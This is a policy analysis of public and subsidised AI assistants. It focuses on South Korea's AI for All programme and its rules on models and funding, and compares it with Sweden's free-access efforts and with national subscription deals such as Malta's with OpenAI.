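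Nagar and Eaves consider the American pilot far too small for the country's researchers. Yet 5,000 H100s could give about 38 million people a few short answers a day at the rate DeepSeek achieved on similar GPUs in 2025. The comparison is rough because the pilot's capacity is scattered over many clusters and cloud accounts, some of which could not hold a large model. Older machines are another problem, and Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* reports that most federal supercomputers are not optimised for the latest AI.

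A grant of GPU-hours also gives an operator no money for a help desk or engineers on night duty. Apertus's co-leader Imanol Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that maintaining a model for civic use involves many tasks that bring researchers no publications or credit towards tenure. Jourdan and colleagues write that research institutes publish weights but do not see running a public service as their mission. A state could solve this by paying a separate operator to run the service and having the research centre provide only the machines. Public AI already works with Jülich and CSCS in roughly this way, though no payment is guaranteed in either direction.

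### Idle public GPUs

If public GPUs stood unused, a government could lend them to a free assistant at little extra cost. South Korea's National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) plans a rule against leaving its machines idle. NIPA will distribute 16,832 government GPUs in 2027, according to *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계* (최, 2026). It has already installed 10,456 (8,160 B200s and 2,296 H200s) and will add 4,360 B300s and 2,016 Vera Rubins starting that year. NIPA puts the combined performance of all 16,832 at that of 23,688 B200s.

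The GPUs will go to Korean developers of foundation models, to government AI projects, and to companies, universities and research institutes that apply. NIPA will favour applicants who have their training data and engineers ready. If a recipient uses 20% or less of its GPUs' capacity in each of the first two months, it must submit a plan for using them. If use stays low after that, NIPA intends to hear the recipient's explanation, then take the GPUs back and give them to someone else.

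If 1,000 B200s ran at 20% of capacity for a year, the unused time would be worth about $49 million at Silicon Data's hourly price. New recipients' use can easily be that low, because a team may receive its GPUs before it has cleaned its data, or finish one experiment and spend weeks analysing the results before it starts the next.

The same rule would suit a public assistant poorly. A cluster built for a peak six times the average uses about 17% of its capacity over the day, so NIPA could class a well-run chat service as a waste of GPUs, depending on how it measures use. A GPU answering a single resident is busy if the agency counts the hours in which it does any work, but nearly idle if the agency compares its output with the maximum. A government running an assistant on shared public machines would need a different test, such as how long residents wait at the busiest hour.

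Lending idle research GPUs to an assistant would be harder than it looks from the totals, because the unused time is spread over many recipients, and each may want its machines back at short notice. A large model also needs a group of linked GPUs that stays together while it answers questions. A router like the Utility's could send residents to whichever groups were free and move them to another group when a research team needed its machines, but the new group would have to reprocess each conversation from the beginning. The operator would still need enough GPUs of its own for evenings when every research team was busy.

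## South Korea's free national service

Under South Korea's AI for All programme (모두의 AI), the government pays for GPUs to run free assistants, rather than relying on spare research computers. Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, run the assistants, which are all due to open on 15 December 2026. As of 6 December, everything known about them comes from plans, official statements and closed testing.

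### From the call for bids to the launch date

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented the programme on 13 July at a budget meeting chaired by President Lee Jae-myung. The ministry invited bids the same day, with a deadline of 11 August, according to Mahoning Matters' *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens* (2026). Six groups applied. Five passed the document review and had to present their plans on 27 August (mt.co.kr's *A 'Everyone's AI' that everyone can use as easily as Hangul* (2026)). The ministry announced the three winners the next morning. It kept the scores and rankings secret at the applicants' request (Nam's *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (2026)).

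Naver, the country's largest mobile platform company, did not bid, although it has its own model, HyperCLOVA X. Nam writes that Naver was reportedly worried about the tight timetable and the requirement to use other companies' models, and expected too little return on its investment. Naver already offers free AI services on its platforms, so the state-backed assistants will compete with a large domestic company as well as foreign ones.

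The ministry had planned to start testing at the end of September (asiae.co.kr, *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao*), but the closed test began on 16 October (유, 2026, *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*). As of 1 December, only people connected with the services could take part. The operators will have had 109 days from selection to launch. Lee Geon-su, the head of Daum, a web portal in KT's group, told partners in October that time was short (안, 2026, *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도*).

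The service planned for launch has become more modest. In July, Bae promised a general chatbot and a public-service agent by the end of the year, with agents for everyone from 2027 (정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*). By late November, the plan was to open with general chatbots and connect specialised agents from 2027, according to 최 and 윤 (2026), in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*. Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that the services would include agents connected to government systems (The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026)), but he did not expect the complete version until the end of 2027. At launch, residents will probably get a chatbot with a few extra functions.

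### How residents will reach the services

On 2 December, the ministry confirmed the launch date and the names of the three services. Each will show the joint brand AI for All next to its own name (김 (2026), in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*). The table combines these details with the models Nam lists.

| Group leader | Service | How residents reach it | Models the group plans to use |
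|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A-dot All (에이닷올) | Telephone calls and text messages | Mainly A.X K2, also Solar Open 2, Motif 3 and K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| KT | Ieum Cube (이음큐브) | App, website, the Daum portal, television and partners' sites | Mainly Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, also Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 and others |
| Kakao | Toktok Baksa (톡톡박사) | The messenger KakaoTalk | Kanana, EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 |

SK Telecom's design is the most unusual. Residents will be able to talk to the assistant by dialing a number, without installing an app, and SK Telecom intends to let other companies' customers use it too. The group is also developing an agent that makes calls itself, which could ask a night clinic how many patients are waiting or a restaurant what it charges for corkage (김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선*). Another planned function would check the user's identity with an existing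 app, then issue any of 83 kinds of official certificate through the government's online portal.

KT is putting its assistant inside websites that people already use. Someone looking for a window air conditioner on Danawa, a price comparison site, could open the assistant there, answer questions about the window and get a comparison of products on sale. The fashion shop Musinsa and the property site Zigbang are also partners. The early version is simpler and mainly answers questions about the weather, shares, well-known people and daily life.

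Kakao has the easiest route to a large audience because KakaoTalk is on almost every Korean phone. It wants 5 million monthly users by the end of December and 10 million by the end of 2027, according to Nam's *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026). A monthly figure counts someone who asks one question the same as someone who uses the assistant every day. Reaching 5 million two weeks after launch would show how many people KakaoTalk can bring to a new feature. Repeat use in February or March would be much better evidence that residents find the assistant helpful.

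### The rules on models

The operators have to rely mainly on Korean models. According to Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, qualifying Korean models must account for at least 50% of each service's model use, and models from other Korean companies for at least another 30%. These shares add up to the 80% minimum for domestic models that Kim and Han (2026) reported in July in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*. Foreign models can therefore account for at most 20%. Nam writes that operators must use both their own models and other companies', so an operator can presumably count its own models toward the 50% but not the 30%.

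How strict this rule is depends on what the ministry counts as use. If it counts requests, an operator could send the hardest fifth to a foreign model. Hard requests tend to need long answers. If each took ten times as many tokens as an ordinary one, the foreign model would write 71% of the text while the operator still met the rule. Counting tokens would prevent this, but it would also discourage operators from using a stronger foreign model for the questions that need it most.

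SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion weights and comes from the government's separate programme to develop sovereign foundation models, which are large general-purpose models built in Korea. KT plans to divide requests between models from several smaller companies according to the task, such as one for reasoning and another for long documents. KT's group also includes the Korean AI chip designer Rebellions, and Kakao's group includes another, FuriosaAI.

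It is unclear how many of these exact versions have published weights. SK Telecom and LG AI Research published the weights of A.X K1 and K-EXAONE, the predecessors of two of these models. The services could run without an open release, because a developer can give its partners a private copy. Kakao's group includes LG AI Research, and KT's includes Upstage and Motif Technologies, which make Solar and Motif. SK Telecom wants to use models from all three developers, but Nam does not list any of them as members of its group. SK Telecom therefore needs either published weights or an agreement with each developer.

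As reported, the rule concerns only where a model comes from. A service that used only closed Korean models would satisfy it, while one built on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, would not. Developers in the sovereign model programme have separate duties to publish weights.

### Why the government is paying

Kim and Han report that only about 2 million of South Korea's 23 million generative AI users pay for it. The government worries that foreign companies could raise prices or restrict use, which would leave the other 21 million with a worse service or none. A domestic alternative would reduce that risk even for people who never used it, if it could take on many new users quickly. The planned capacity of 10 million daily users would cover only some of them.

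Officials also say that everyone should learn to use AI, as they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic. *Everyone's AI*, a newsletter column by democracyatwork that supports public AI but criticises this programme, cites a survey in which 59% of the population used AI, compared with 32% of "digitally vulnerable" people such as older and low-income residents. The 59% probably includes people who use AI other than chatbots, since 23 million chatbot users would be about 44% of the population.

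Price is unlikely to explain most of this gap, because older and poorer residents could already use the free versions of foreign chatbots. A free service that required a new app and typed questions might not lead them to use AI more. SK Telecom's telephone number is more promising, and the ministry could test whether it helps by publishing usage figures by age and income.

The third reason is industrial. The government expects Korean models to improve as more people use them. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, wrote in July that the state would carry the early risks and step back once the market could support itself (최 (2026), in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*). A ministry official said the programme's ultimate goal is for domestic services to be able to replace foreign models. Pranab Baruah, a technology policy expert quoted by Han, calls the programme "essentially an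 industrial policy".

The rule on models supports Baruah's reading. A ministry that wanted only to give people a good free assistant would let operators choose the model that answered best. The restriction harms residents whenever a foreign model would have given them a better answer. The government can reply that a country without its own developers would have no alternative if foreign suppliers withdrew, but that possible future benefit to the country does not help a resident who has a question about a pension today.

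### Who pays, and for how long

For 2026, the state is supplying 512 B200 GPUs for free. In July, it planned to give 256 to the highest-ranked group and 128 to each of the others. Because the ranking is secret, the public cannot tell which group received the larger share. democracyatwork reports that the tender also requires operators to match the state's computing power at their own expense, which would bring the total to the equivalent of about 1,000 GPUs.

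The state will start paying running costs in 2027. Financial News' *'AI for All' Government Subsidies to be Differentiatedly Distributed to 3 Companies* (2026) breaks down the proposed budget of 250 billion won:

- 170 billion won for GPUs, divided between the groups according to use
- 30 billion won for running the services, 10 billion for each group
- 50 billion won to develop agents

For 2,000 rented B200s, the first item comes to about $6.70 per GPU-hour, just below the November market price. The ministry will calculate each group's share retrospectively every three or six months, starting as early as March 2027. It does not intend to drop a group for having few users.

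This formula gives operators a reason to attract people, but it has two weaknesses. First, the budget is fixed at 170 billion won, so if all three services doubled their traffic, each group would receive the same amount for twice the work unless the ministry raised it. Second, the formula rewards activity whether or not it helps anyone. KT could raise its count by having the assistant appear automatically in every product search on a partner's site, and if the ministry measured tokens, any of the three could raise its count by making answers longer. Paying partly for completed tasks, such as a benefit application that the responsible office accepted, would be harder to exploit, though it would suit agents better than chat.

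Financial News reports that the operators may introduce paid premium tiers from the second half of 2027. Until then, they may earn money from advertisements that do not seriously disrupt the service. An official predicted that the companies would be careful because advertisements distract users. According to democracyatwork, use will stay free through 2028. Both reports can be true if a basic version stays free after the paid tiers begin, but the operators would then choose what residents get for free.

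democracyatwork also reports, citing the bidding notice, that state support ends on 31 December 2030 and that operators must build their own revenue models. The column is not reliable on every point. It lists Naver among the developers still competing in the sovereign model programme, which had eliminated Naver in January. But Korean reporting agrees with it about the direction. Financial News gives 2030 as the end of the evaluations and of the period in which the ministry expects to keep the budget steady. Kim and Han report that support will shrink as operators begin to earn revenue, and 최 and 윤 list a business model that can keep the service free afterwards among the unsolved problems.

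The column reports that the ministry named users' prompts as an asset from which operators could earn money. The wording comes only from democracyatwork, but officials have since spoken in similar terms. On 1 December, Bae said the government would treat citizens as producers of data and economic value, not simply as users (송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*). At the same meeting, Lee argued that the assistants get smarter as people use them more, and proposed a "data dividend" to reward heavy users.

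A dividend tied to the amount of use would be expensive, because the state would pay for the computing and then pay the user as well. People would also have a reason to generate questions by machine to earn more. For training, a clear correction of a wrong answer about tax is probably more useful than a hundred requests for the weather. A dividend for useful corrections would make more sense, but someone would have to judge which corrections were useful.

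### The president's objection to a free service

Two weeks before the launch, President Lee told the cabinet that making the service free was "not very desirable" because people place little value on free things (최, 2026, *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*). He wanted a method that was not free but put no burden on residents. One option is to charge a fee and return at least as much in local currency, a voucher that people can spend in their own area. Another is to give residents vouchers for AI services and make the operators compete for them.

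Bae took the opposite view at the same meeting, saying that AI for All was attractive because it would give people something close to a paid foreign service for free. 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) still describes the service as free, with vouchers and the data dividend under review. The ministry's announcement the next day, as 김 reports it, mentions no fee.

A fee with a refund would add work without raising money. The operators would have to collect payments from millions of people, and residents who have no bank card or don't trust the refund might not use the service. These residents likely include many of the people who use AI least.

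Vouchers are a more serious proposal. Lee complained that companies have no reason to work hard if they keep receiving a fixed amount, but under the ministry's formula only 12% of the 2027 budget is a fixed payment to operators, and 68% already depends on use. Vouchers would still change who decides, because the money would go to the operator each resident chose. The ministry's formula is based on the volume of use, so one person running an agent all day can count for more than a hundred people who ask one question each, whereas equal vouchers would count everyone the same. However, Bae said in September that the programme would not set the groups against each other, so the government has not yet decided how much competition it wants.

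### Quality, sustainability and private platforms

Bae also told the cabinet that AI for All had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign AI. 송 reports the figure without naming the test, the rival model or the version of the service, so it is nearly impossible to assess. A Korean model could come close to the best closed models in conversation but fall far behind them as an agent, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does.

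No independent test of the three services had appeared by 6 December. democracyatwork mentions that HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-4 in Korean, but this is little help because Naver, which develops HyperCLOVA X, is not taking part and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The column recommends that the government publish a quarterly comparison with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Korean-language tasks. This would be cheap, and including benefit rules and official forms would test what the ministry says will set the service apart.

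The same column raises the concern that people who can afford a foreign subscription may use both services, while everyone else has only the weaker national one. But people without a subscription would be no worse off than today, since they can still use the free versions of foreign services.

The ministry and the operators accept that they cannot win by offering an ordinary chatbot. Bae said in September that the project will have failed if it has no clear advantage over foreign AI. Kim Ji-hoon of SK Telecom said the company does not want to compete with global firms on the same terms and is concentrating on what Koreans find lacking in existing services. The service's best chances of an advantage are in certificates, benefit applications and telephone calls. These need access to government systems more than a frontier model, and foreign companies would find that access hard to get. However,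 these functions will arrive late. In November, NIPA, which distributes the government's GPUs, was still discussing privacy and safety measures with the operators. It plans to add agents for train tickets and public benefits in 2027.

Critics outside the country have focused on cost. Han reports that a Reddit post about the plan drew more than 13,000 upvotes, and that users there doubted unlimited access could last. The ministry says it expects no budget cut before 2030, which covers the period of state support, but a later parliament or president could still make one. If an operator has not found enough revenue by 2030, it could shrink the free version or close it.

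The programme also depends on platforms that the state does not control. About 97% of Korean internet users have KakaoTalk, according to democracyatwork, and Kakao signed a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025. Kakao can therefore promote a state-backed assistant and a foreign one to the same people, and choose which to display more prominently. The government chose several operators to avoid a monopoly, and SK Telecom's telephone line lets residents reach the service without going through Kakao.

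A state app would have avoided this dependence but would have had to start with no users. The South Korean government recently had this problem with its AI textbooks, which schools largely failed to take up, according to democracyatwork. For a service that has to reach people who have never tried a chatbot, using a familiar messenger or a telephone number seems worth the loss of control, at least in the first years.

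### Private operators on GPUs the state pays for

AI for All subsidizes private operators. The state pays for GPUs and part of the running costs and sets the shares for Korean models, but it owns no assistant. The companies build the services, manage the relationship with customers and decide most of what residents see. Because the government has not tried to run a national AI service itself, the program doesn't show whether a government can.

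The arrangement let the ministry go from a call for bids to a launch date in five months, with engineers and customer service it did not have to hire. It does less to meet the Public AI Network's standard, under which public AI should have ultimate public control and permanent funding. The ministry controls the service mainly through funding. It can pay a group less when use falls, but the reported terms don't give it a version of the service that it could transfer to someone else.

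If SK Telecom left the programme in 2031, its users could move to KT or Kakao, but the telephone service would end unless another company rebuilt it. If the weights of A.X K2 or its successor had been published, a new operator could at least keep the same model and test only the parts around it. Otherwise, it would need SK Telecom's permission or a different model. The government could prevent this by requiring each operator to leave a usable copy of its model and software with a public body. The first evaluation in March would be a good time to add that condition.

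## Public service, purchased subscriptions or commercial free tiers

Most people with an internet connection can already use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude without paying. For ordinary questions in a widely spoken language, a public assistant adds little to these free versions today. It is more useful when a task involves government records, residents need help in person, or a company might withdraw its service. Governments can also buy paid subscriptions for their residents, as Malta has done since May 2026.

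### The case for a public competitor

The security technologist Bruce Schneier has argued since 2023 for an "AI public option". The term comes from American health policy, where it means a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* presents an AI public option as a counterbalance to corporate AI, not a replacement. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) proposes that public institutions develop and run models that private companies would have to match or beat to win business.

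Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, made a broader proposal on 31 May 2026. According to a summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), he wants a publicly controlled frontier model, cheaper computing for universities and public agencies, and AI that helps people deal with government services. He also wants the state to guarantee a market for AI solutions to public problems, much as the US government did for Covid vaccines.

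A public chatbot can't put pressure on free commercial ones by charging less, as a public insurance plan can with private insurers. It would have to compete on something else, such as privacy or openness about training data. Sanders and Schneier give Apertus as their example. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks, but rate it far above them on transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU rules. They name no company that has changed its behaviour because of Apertus, and the service that hosts it has thousands of daily users, probably too few to worry a large company.

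A parliament could also set many of these standards by law, for example by forbidding companies to train on residents' conversations without consent. A public service would still help, because companies would find it harder to call a rule impractical if a working assistant already followed it.

Companies have little commercial reason to test a chatbot on the housing rules of a small country, or to help a pensioner use it at the local library. A state can meet some of these needs without running a model. For example, it could publish its benefit rules in a form that any chatbot can read, which would improve the ones people already use. The case for a public chatbot is stronger when the task requires someone's tax or health records, which a government may not want to hand to a foreign company.

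The argument that free services may be withdrawn is more convincing. In Inside AI Policy's *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation*, Schneier says that a public option would offer greater guarantees of availability if a competent and accountable agency ran it. Governments also cancel free services, but a state with its own GPUs and a copy of the weights can at least choose to keep the service running.

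A government that only wants to protect residents' access to basic chat could run an open-weight model on a small cluster. This precaution would be much cheaper and far less drastic than the remedy Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

### Whether governments can keep up

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank that favours free markets, answered Klein in June 2026 with *The government has no business in AI*, which argues that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. CEI points to the US tax agency, which recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems, and to Healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013. It adds that politicians would choose data centre sites to please voters and donors, and would attach costly conditions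 such as union labour or American equipment.

The objection about pace is strong against Klein's proposal for a frontier model, as the two-year lag of the first Apertus suggests. It is much weaker against a service that runs other developers' models, because the operator can switch to a better model when one appears.

Healthcare.gov is a better comparison for a public assistant than for a model, because it was the website that failed at launch. University services such as GWDG's Chat AI show that public bodies can run chatbots for people who already have logins. No government has yet shown that it can do the same for a whole population on launch day, when millions of people may try to sign in at once.

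Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, makes a more detailed criticism in *A critique of the call for public AI*, a response to the Vanderbilt paper proposing that the US government own and operate its own computing, data and models. He considers staffing the biggest obstacle and calls the paper's idea of finding "more affordable mission-driven staff" absurd. Higher salaries would not be enough, because people with these skills also expect a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

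A service that downloads a model needs good engineers, but not researchers who can train one at the frontier. If the 30 staff in the worked example of a purchased cluster cost three times as much, the yearly cost per daily user would rise from about $4 to $6. The operator could afford that, but Lockwood's point about the workplace would still apply. A government department with slow hiring and rigid pay grades might be unable to fill any of the posts at the salaries it was allowed to offer.

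Lockwood also argues that advocates of public AI ignore partnerships that already work. The US Department of Energy pays a contractor to run Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and computer companies build its machines. Much AI software is open source, so public bodies can use it and contribute to it. This criticism applies more to the Vanderbilt paper than to Schneier, who said in 2023 that governments need not own the whole supply chain. Lockwood's examples support one kind of public assistant, in which the state owns the cluster and hires a contractor to run it.

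Another objection is that public money displaces private investment. CEI similarly complains that the state would compete for scarce chips and engineers with the best-funded companies in history. But answering a question takes GPUs whether the service is public or private, so a resident who switches from ChatGPT to a public assistant adds little to total demand. The extra demand comes mostly from GPUs that a national cluster needs for its busiest hour but leaves idle for much of the day.

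A free public assistant could also take customers from local companies. Start-ups that sell general chat already compete with free products from OpenAI and Google, so one more probably makes little difference to them. A start-up that sells help with tax forms has more to lose, because a public assistant would have an advantage in that area.

### Sweden's two attempts at free access

Sweden's government appointed a commission in December 2023 to propose ways to increase the use of AI. The AI Commission (2024) recommended that the state offer all citizens free access to a selection of AI services that it had checked for quality, through a public portal called the AI Hub. The commission modelled this on the home PC reform of the 1990s, which used tax breaks to help households get computers. Computer Weekly's *Swedish commission delivers roadmap to drive artificial intelligence reforms* describes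 a plan to let people log in and use paid versions of tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for limited periods.

The commission asked for 10 million kronor a year for the hub, or about $1.1 million. Even if all of that went to subscriptions, it would buy only about 4,500 at ChatGPT Plus's list price of $20 a month. The commission therefore left the main expense open and wanted a task force to negotiate with suppliers, cap the total cost and decide how long the offer should last.

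Erik Slottner, the minister responsible, said the government shared the commission's sense of urgency. His ministry was to review the proposals before acting on them in 2025. Two members of the commission, Olof Hernell and Nicklas Berild Lundblad, then set up a private foundation with Joel Hellermark, founder of the Swedish AI company Sana. The commission's chair, Carl-Henric Svanberg, donated to it.

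The foundation's Swedish AI Reform offered 2.3 million civil servants, students, teachers, researchers and non-profit employees two years of free access to Sana's assistant. Stokel-Walker (2025), in *What Happens When You Give Millions of People Free Access to AI?*, reports that Sana matched 12 million kronor in private donations. The total of about $2.6 million was little more than a dollar per eligible person, so it could cover everyone only if most used the assistant very little or not at all.

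By October 2025, only "a few thousand" people had accepted the offer, according to Olivia Elf, Sana's head of operations. That was probably less than half a percent of those eligible. Elf said uptake was low partly because the programme was aimed at people who were unlikely to start using AI on their own. But students and teachers are not an obvious choice for that purpose, and pensioners could join only if they belonged to an eligible group. Sana's *Swedish AI Reform* now says that applications are temporarily closed.

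The state proposal had a wider reach but no settled budget. The private programme could start quickly, but it depended on a few donors and one company's product. The software company Workday bought Sana in 2025 for a reported $1.1 billion, and a state that builds on a donated service has no say over such a sale.

### Which national deals governments have signed

On 16 May 2026, OpenAI and the Maltese government announced a deal for Malta's whole population, under which citizens can have ChatGPT Plus free for a year after completing a course by the University of Malta (OpenAI, 2026). The course takes about two hours, and people who finish it can choose Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot instead of ChatGPT Plus (Government of Malta, 2026). Residents aged 14 or over and Maltese citizens abroad can take part if they have a national digital identity account, according to Neural's *Everything You Need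 to Know About Malta's AI for All (AI4All) Scheme*.

The price is secret. When the opposition MP Darren Carabott asked the government to publish its agreement with OpenAI, the minister, Silvio Schembri, refused, saying it contained commercially sensitive information (Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*). He offered to show it to Carabott in confidence.

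About 32,000 people had completed the course by early November. If all of them had chosen ChatGPT Plus, their subscriptions would have cost $7.7 million at the list price. Subscriptions for all 574,000 inhabitants would cost $138 million a year. The course therefore limits the government's spending as well as teaching people about AI.

The first free subscriptions will expire around the middle of 2027. Unless the government extends the offer, users will then have to pay or return to the free version. By then, many will have a year of conversations and settings in ChatGPT, which will make it harder for the government to move them to another supplier.

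OpenAI's agreement with the United Arab Emirates included no free individual subscriptions, though some media reported that every resident would get ChatGPT Plus for free. They had misread OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which said in May 2025 that the country would become the first to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) corrected them a few days later.

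In Britain, there were only talks. Mitchell (2025) in The Independent cites a Guardian report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed premium access for all UK residents with the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. The deal would have cost up to £2 billion, but Kyle reportedly never took it very seriously. The government told The Guardian that it did not recognise the claims. Spread over about 69 million people, £2 billion would be £29 each, roughly a sixth of the annual list price, so OpenAI may have planned a large discount or expected most people not to use the offer.

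OpenAI also works with Estonia and Greece, but describes this work as support for their education systems, not as subscriptions for everyone. Abd. Halim (2026), in *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*, reports that Malaysia's programme for young people will provide another 100,000 free AI subscriptions after an encouraging response.

In the United States, governments have bought access for their own employees. Under a September 2026 agreement, OpenAI waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and charges half price for usage (OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). The offer covers federal, state, local and tribal governments. On 4 December, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* announced a statewide agreement on similar terms.

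### The routes compared

The table compares four ways for residents to get an assistant. The figures for public and subsidised services come from the worked example for 3 million people and from South Korea's budget proposal.

| | Public service with an open-weight model | Subsidised private operators | Purchased subscriptions | Commercial free versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model quality | Close to the best in chat, far behind on long agent tasks | Depends on the rules; South Korea requires mostly domestic models | Strong closed models, within the subscription's limits | Closed models, usually with tighter limits |
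| Yearly cost to the state | About $4 to $18 per daily user | About $17 per planned daily user in South Korea | $240 per subscriber at ChatGPT Plus's list price | Nothing |
| Control of data | Conversations can stay on public machines | Operators hold the data under terms the state sets | The supplier holds the data under a contract | The supplier's standard terms apply |
| Changing supplier | The operator can replace the model or the host | Residents can switch operators, but the state may have nothing to transfer | Possible when the contract ends, though users may lose their history | Each resident can switch at any time |
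| Speed of launch | Weeks for a small service on borrowed GPUs, much longer if the state builds a data centre | Five months in South Korea | Malta began in the month of the announcement, after talks of unknown length | Already available |

Buying access need not cost as much as the list price of subscriptions suggests. A subscription costs the same whether someone uses it every day or never, while the US agreement charges only for usage. At half of July's prices for leading closed models, providing a resident with 2,000 output tokens a day would cost $4 to $11 a year, plus input charges. A government that could get such terms for its residents might pay no more than it would for its own cluster.

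A government that bought usage would still depend on its supplier. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford who advises governments, tells Stokel-Walker that governments should stay as independent as possible of any one company or cloud. A contract can fix the price and require the supplier to let users export their conversations, but it can't force the company to renew.

A state could also combine these routes. It could leave everyday chat to the free commercial versions, run an open-weight assistant for benefits and tax, and buy subscriptions to stronger closed models for schools or small businesses that need agents. This would cost less than giving everyone the most expensive option, but residents might not know which assistant to use for which task.

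### Bargaining with an open-weight alternative

A government can bargain better if it can credibly refuse a company's offer. Suppose it has tested a public service that would cost $9 per user, and a company offers a closed assistant for $40 per user. The government should accept only if it thinks the stronger model and extra tools are worth at least the additional $31. Without a service of its own, it has to accept the offer or leave residents with whatever companies provide free.

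The threat is credible only if officials have tested an open-weight model in the country's languages, found an operator and worked out how to move users. A pilot on two rented servers, at about $1 million a year before staff, would give the government real figures on cost and quality before it negotiated a national contract. The government would have less leverage if it wanted the service to handle long agent tasks, where open models are weaker.

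The Vanderbilt paper similarly claims that companies would offer better prices if they knew the government could do the work itself. Lockwood rejects this and asks for a single example from the history of the largest supercomputers. Lockwood thinks those projects run late because they involve new technology, not because the government lets companies take advantage of it. Lockwood also warns that a government with unrealistic demands may get no offers, since AI companies have plenty of other customers.

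Those supercomputers are one-off machines, whereas many companies already sell tokens from the same open-weight models. A government can therefore replace a chat supplier much more easily than the only company able to build a particular machine. This makes the effect on prices plausible for chat, but the known contracts don't demonstrate it.

The US agreement has generous terms. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists no minimum order, a price protected until the end of 2028 and "most-favored pricing", which normally entitles a buyer to any better price the seller gives a comparable customer. Open-weight models may have helped the government obtain these terms, but so may competition from Anthropic and Google, the size of the federal workforce, or OpenAI's wish to get public employees used to ChatGPT. OpenAI had already extended the federal offer to every state, so California's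 similar discount is not separate evidence that open-weight models helped.

Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether Malta's government got a good price, so its contract isn't a useful comparison. Secrecy favours the supplier, which knows what every other customer pays. If governments published what they paid, researchers could check whether those with a working public service got better offers.

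### Who takes up free access, and what they gain

Malta provides the best figures on uptake. More than 29,000 people registered in the first seven weeks, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November, about 50,000 had applied. If the two counts measure the same thing, new registrations fell from about 4,100 a week to about 1,250. The 32,000 people who had finished the course made up between 5% and 6% of the population. That is a large share for a voluntary course, but far below the universal uptake suggested by the programme's name, which means "AI for All".

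These figures do not show how many people began using AI because of the programme. Illum's *Aktar minn 91% tal-istudenti jużaw l-intelliġenza artifiċjali kull ġimgħa* reports a survey in which more than 91% of students in Malta used AI every week, so a student who took the course may only have replaced a free version with a better one. The course also requires a digital identity and two hours online, which are likely to put off the people with the least experience of computers.

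Price does not appear to have been the main barrier to using AI tools in Sweden before the AI Commission made its proposal. The commission cites a survey in which 60% of people aged 18 to 34 had used an AI tool in 2023, compared with 5% of those aged 65 to 84. ChatGPT, the most popular tool, already had a free version.

The commission seems to have recognised this. Besides the portal, it asked for 100 million kronor a year for public libraries, partly so that people could try AI tools for free, and the same amount for adult education. It also wanted staff at libraries and government service centres to show people how to use the tools. Each yearly sum would be ten times the AI Hub's budget, and the money would probably help older residents more than better models would.

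Much less is known about what people gain. Daniel Vare, a project manager at a Stockholm university, tells Stokel-Walker that Sana's assistant helps with the tone of emails and with reminders about funding deadlines. But Vare would not pay for it yet and does not trust it with confidential material. Niklas Ek, who works for a children's health charity, says most of its staff now use AI every day. Both are satisfied users whom a reporter interviewed, and they may well have found another assistant without the programme.

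The AI Commission also cites an analysis of Swedish data in which people with less education seemed to gain slightly more from AI, because it can help them do more advanced work. The differences were small, and the researchers were cautious about them. The analysis concerns jobs, so it provides little evidence on whether a free assistant helps someone obtain a benefit or understand a hospital letter.

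Supporters of free access often point to the home PC reform. Oscar Werner, who runs a Stockholm technology company, tells Stokel-Walker that it gave about a million Swedes a computer early, when the country had 4.4 million households. The comparison is imperfect because families who could not afford a computer in the 1990s had no free version at home, whereas residents today can use a free chatbot on the phone they already own. Sweden also deregulated its mobile market soon afterwards, so it is hard to say how much the PC reform contributed to companies such as Spotify and Klarna.

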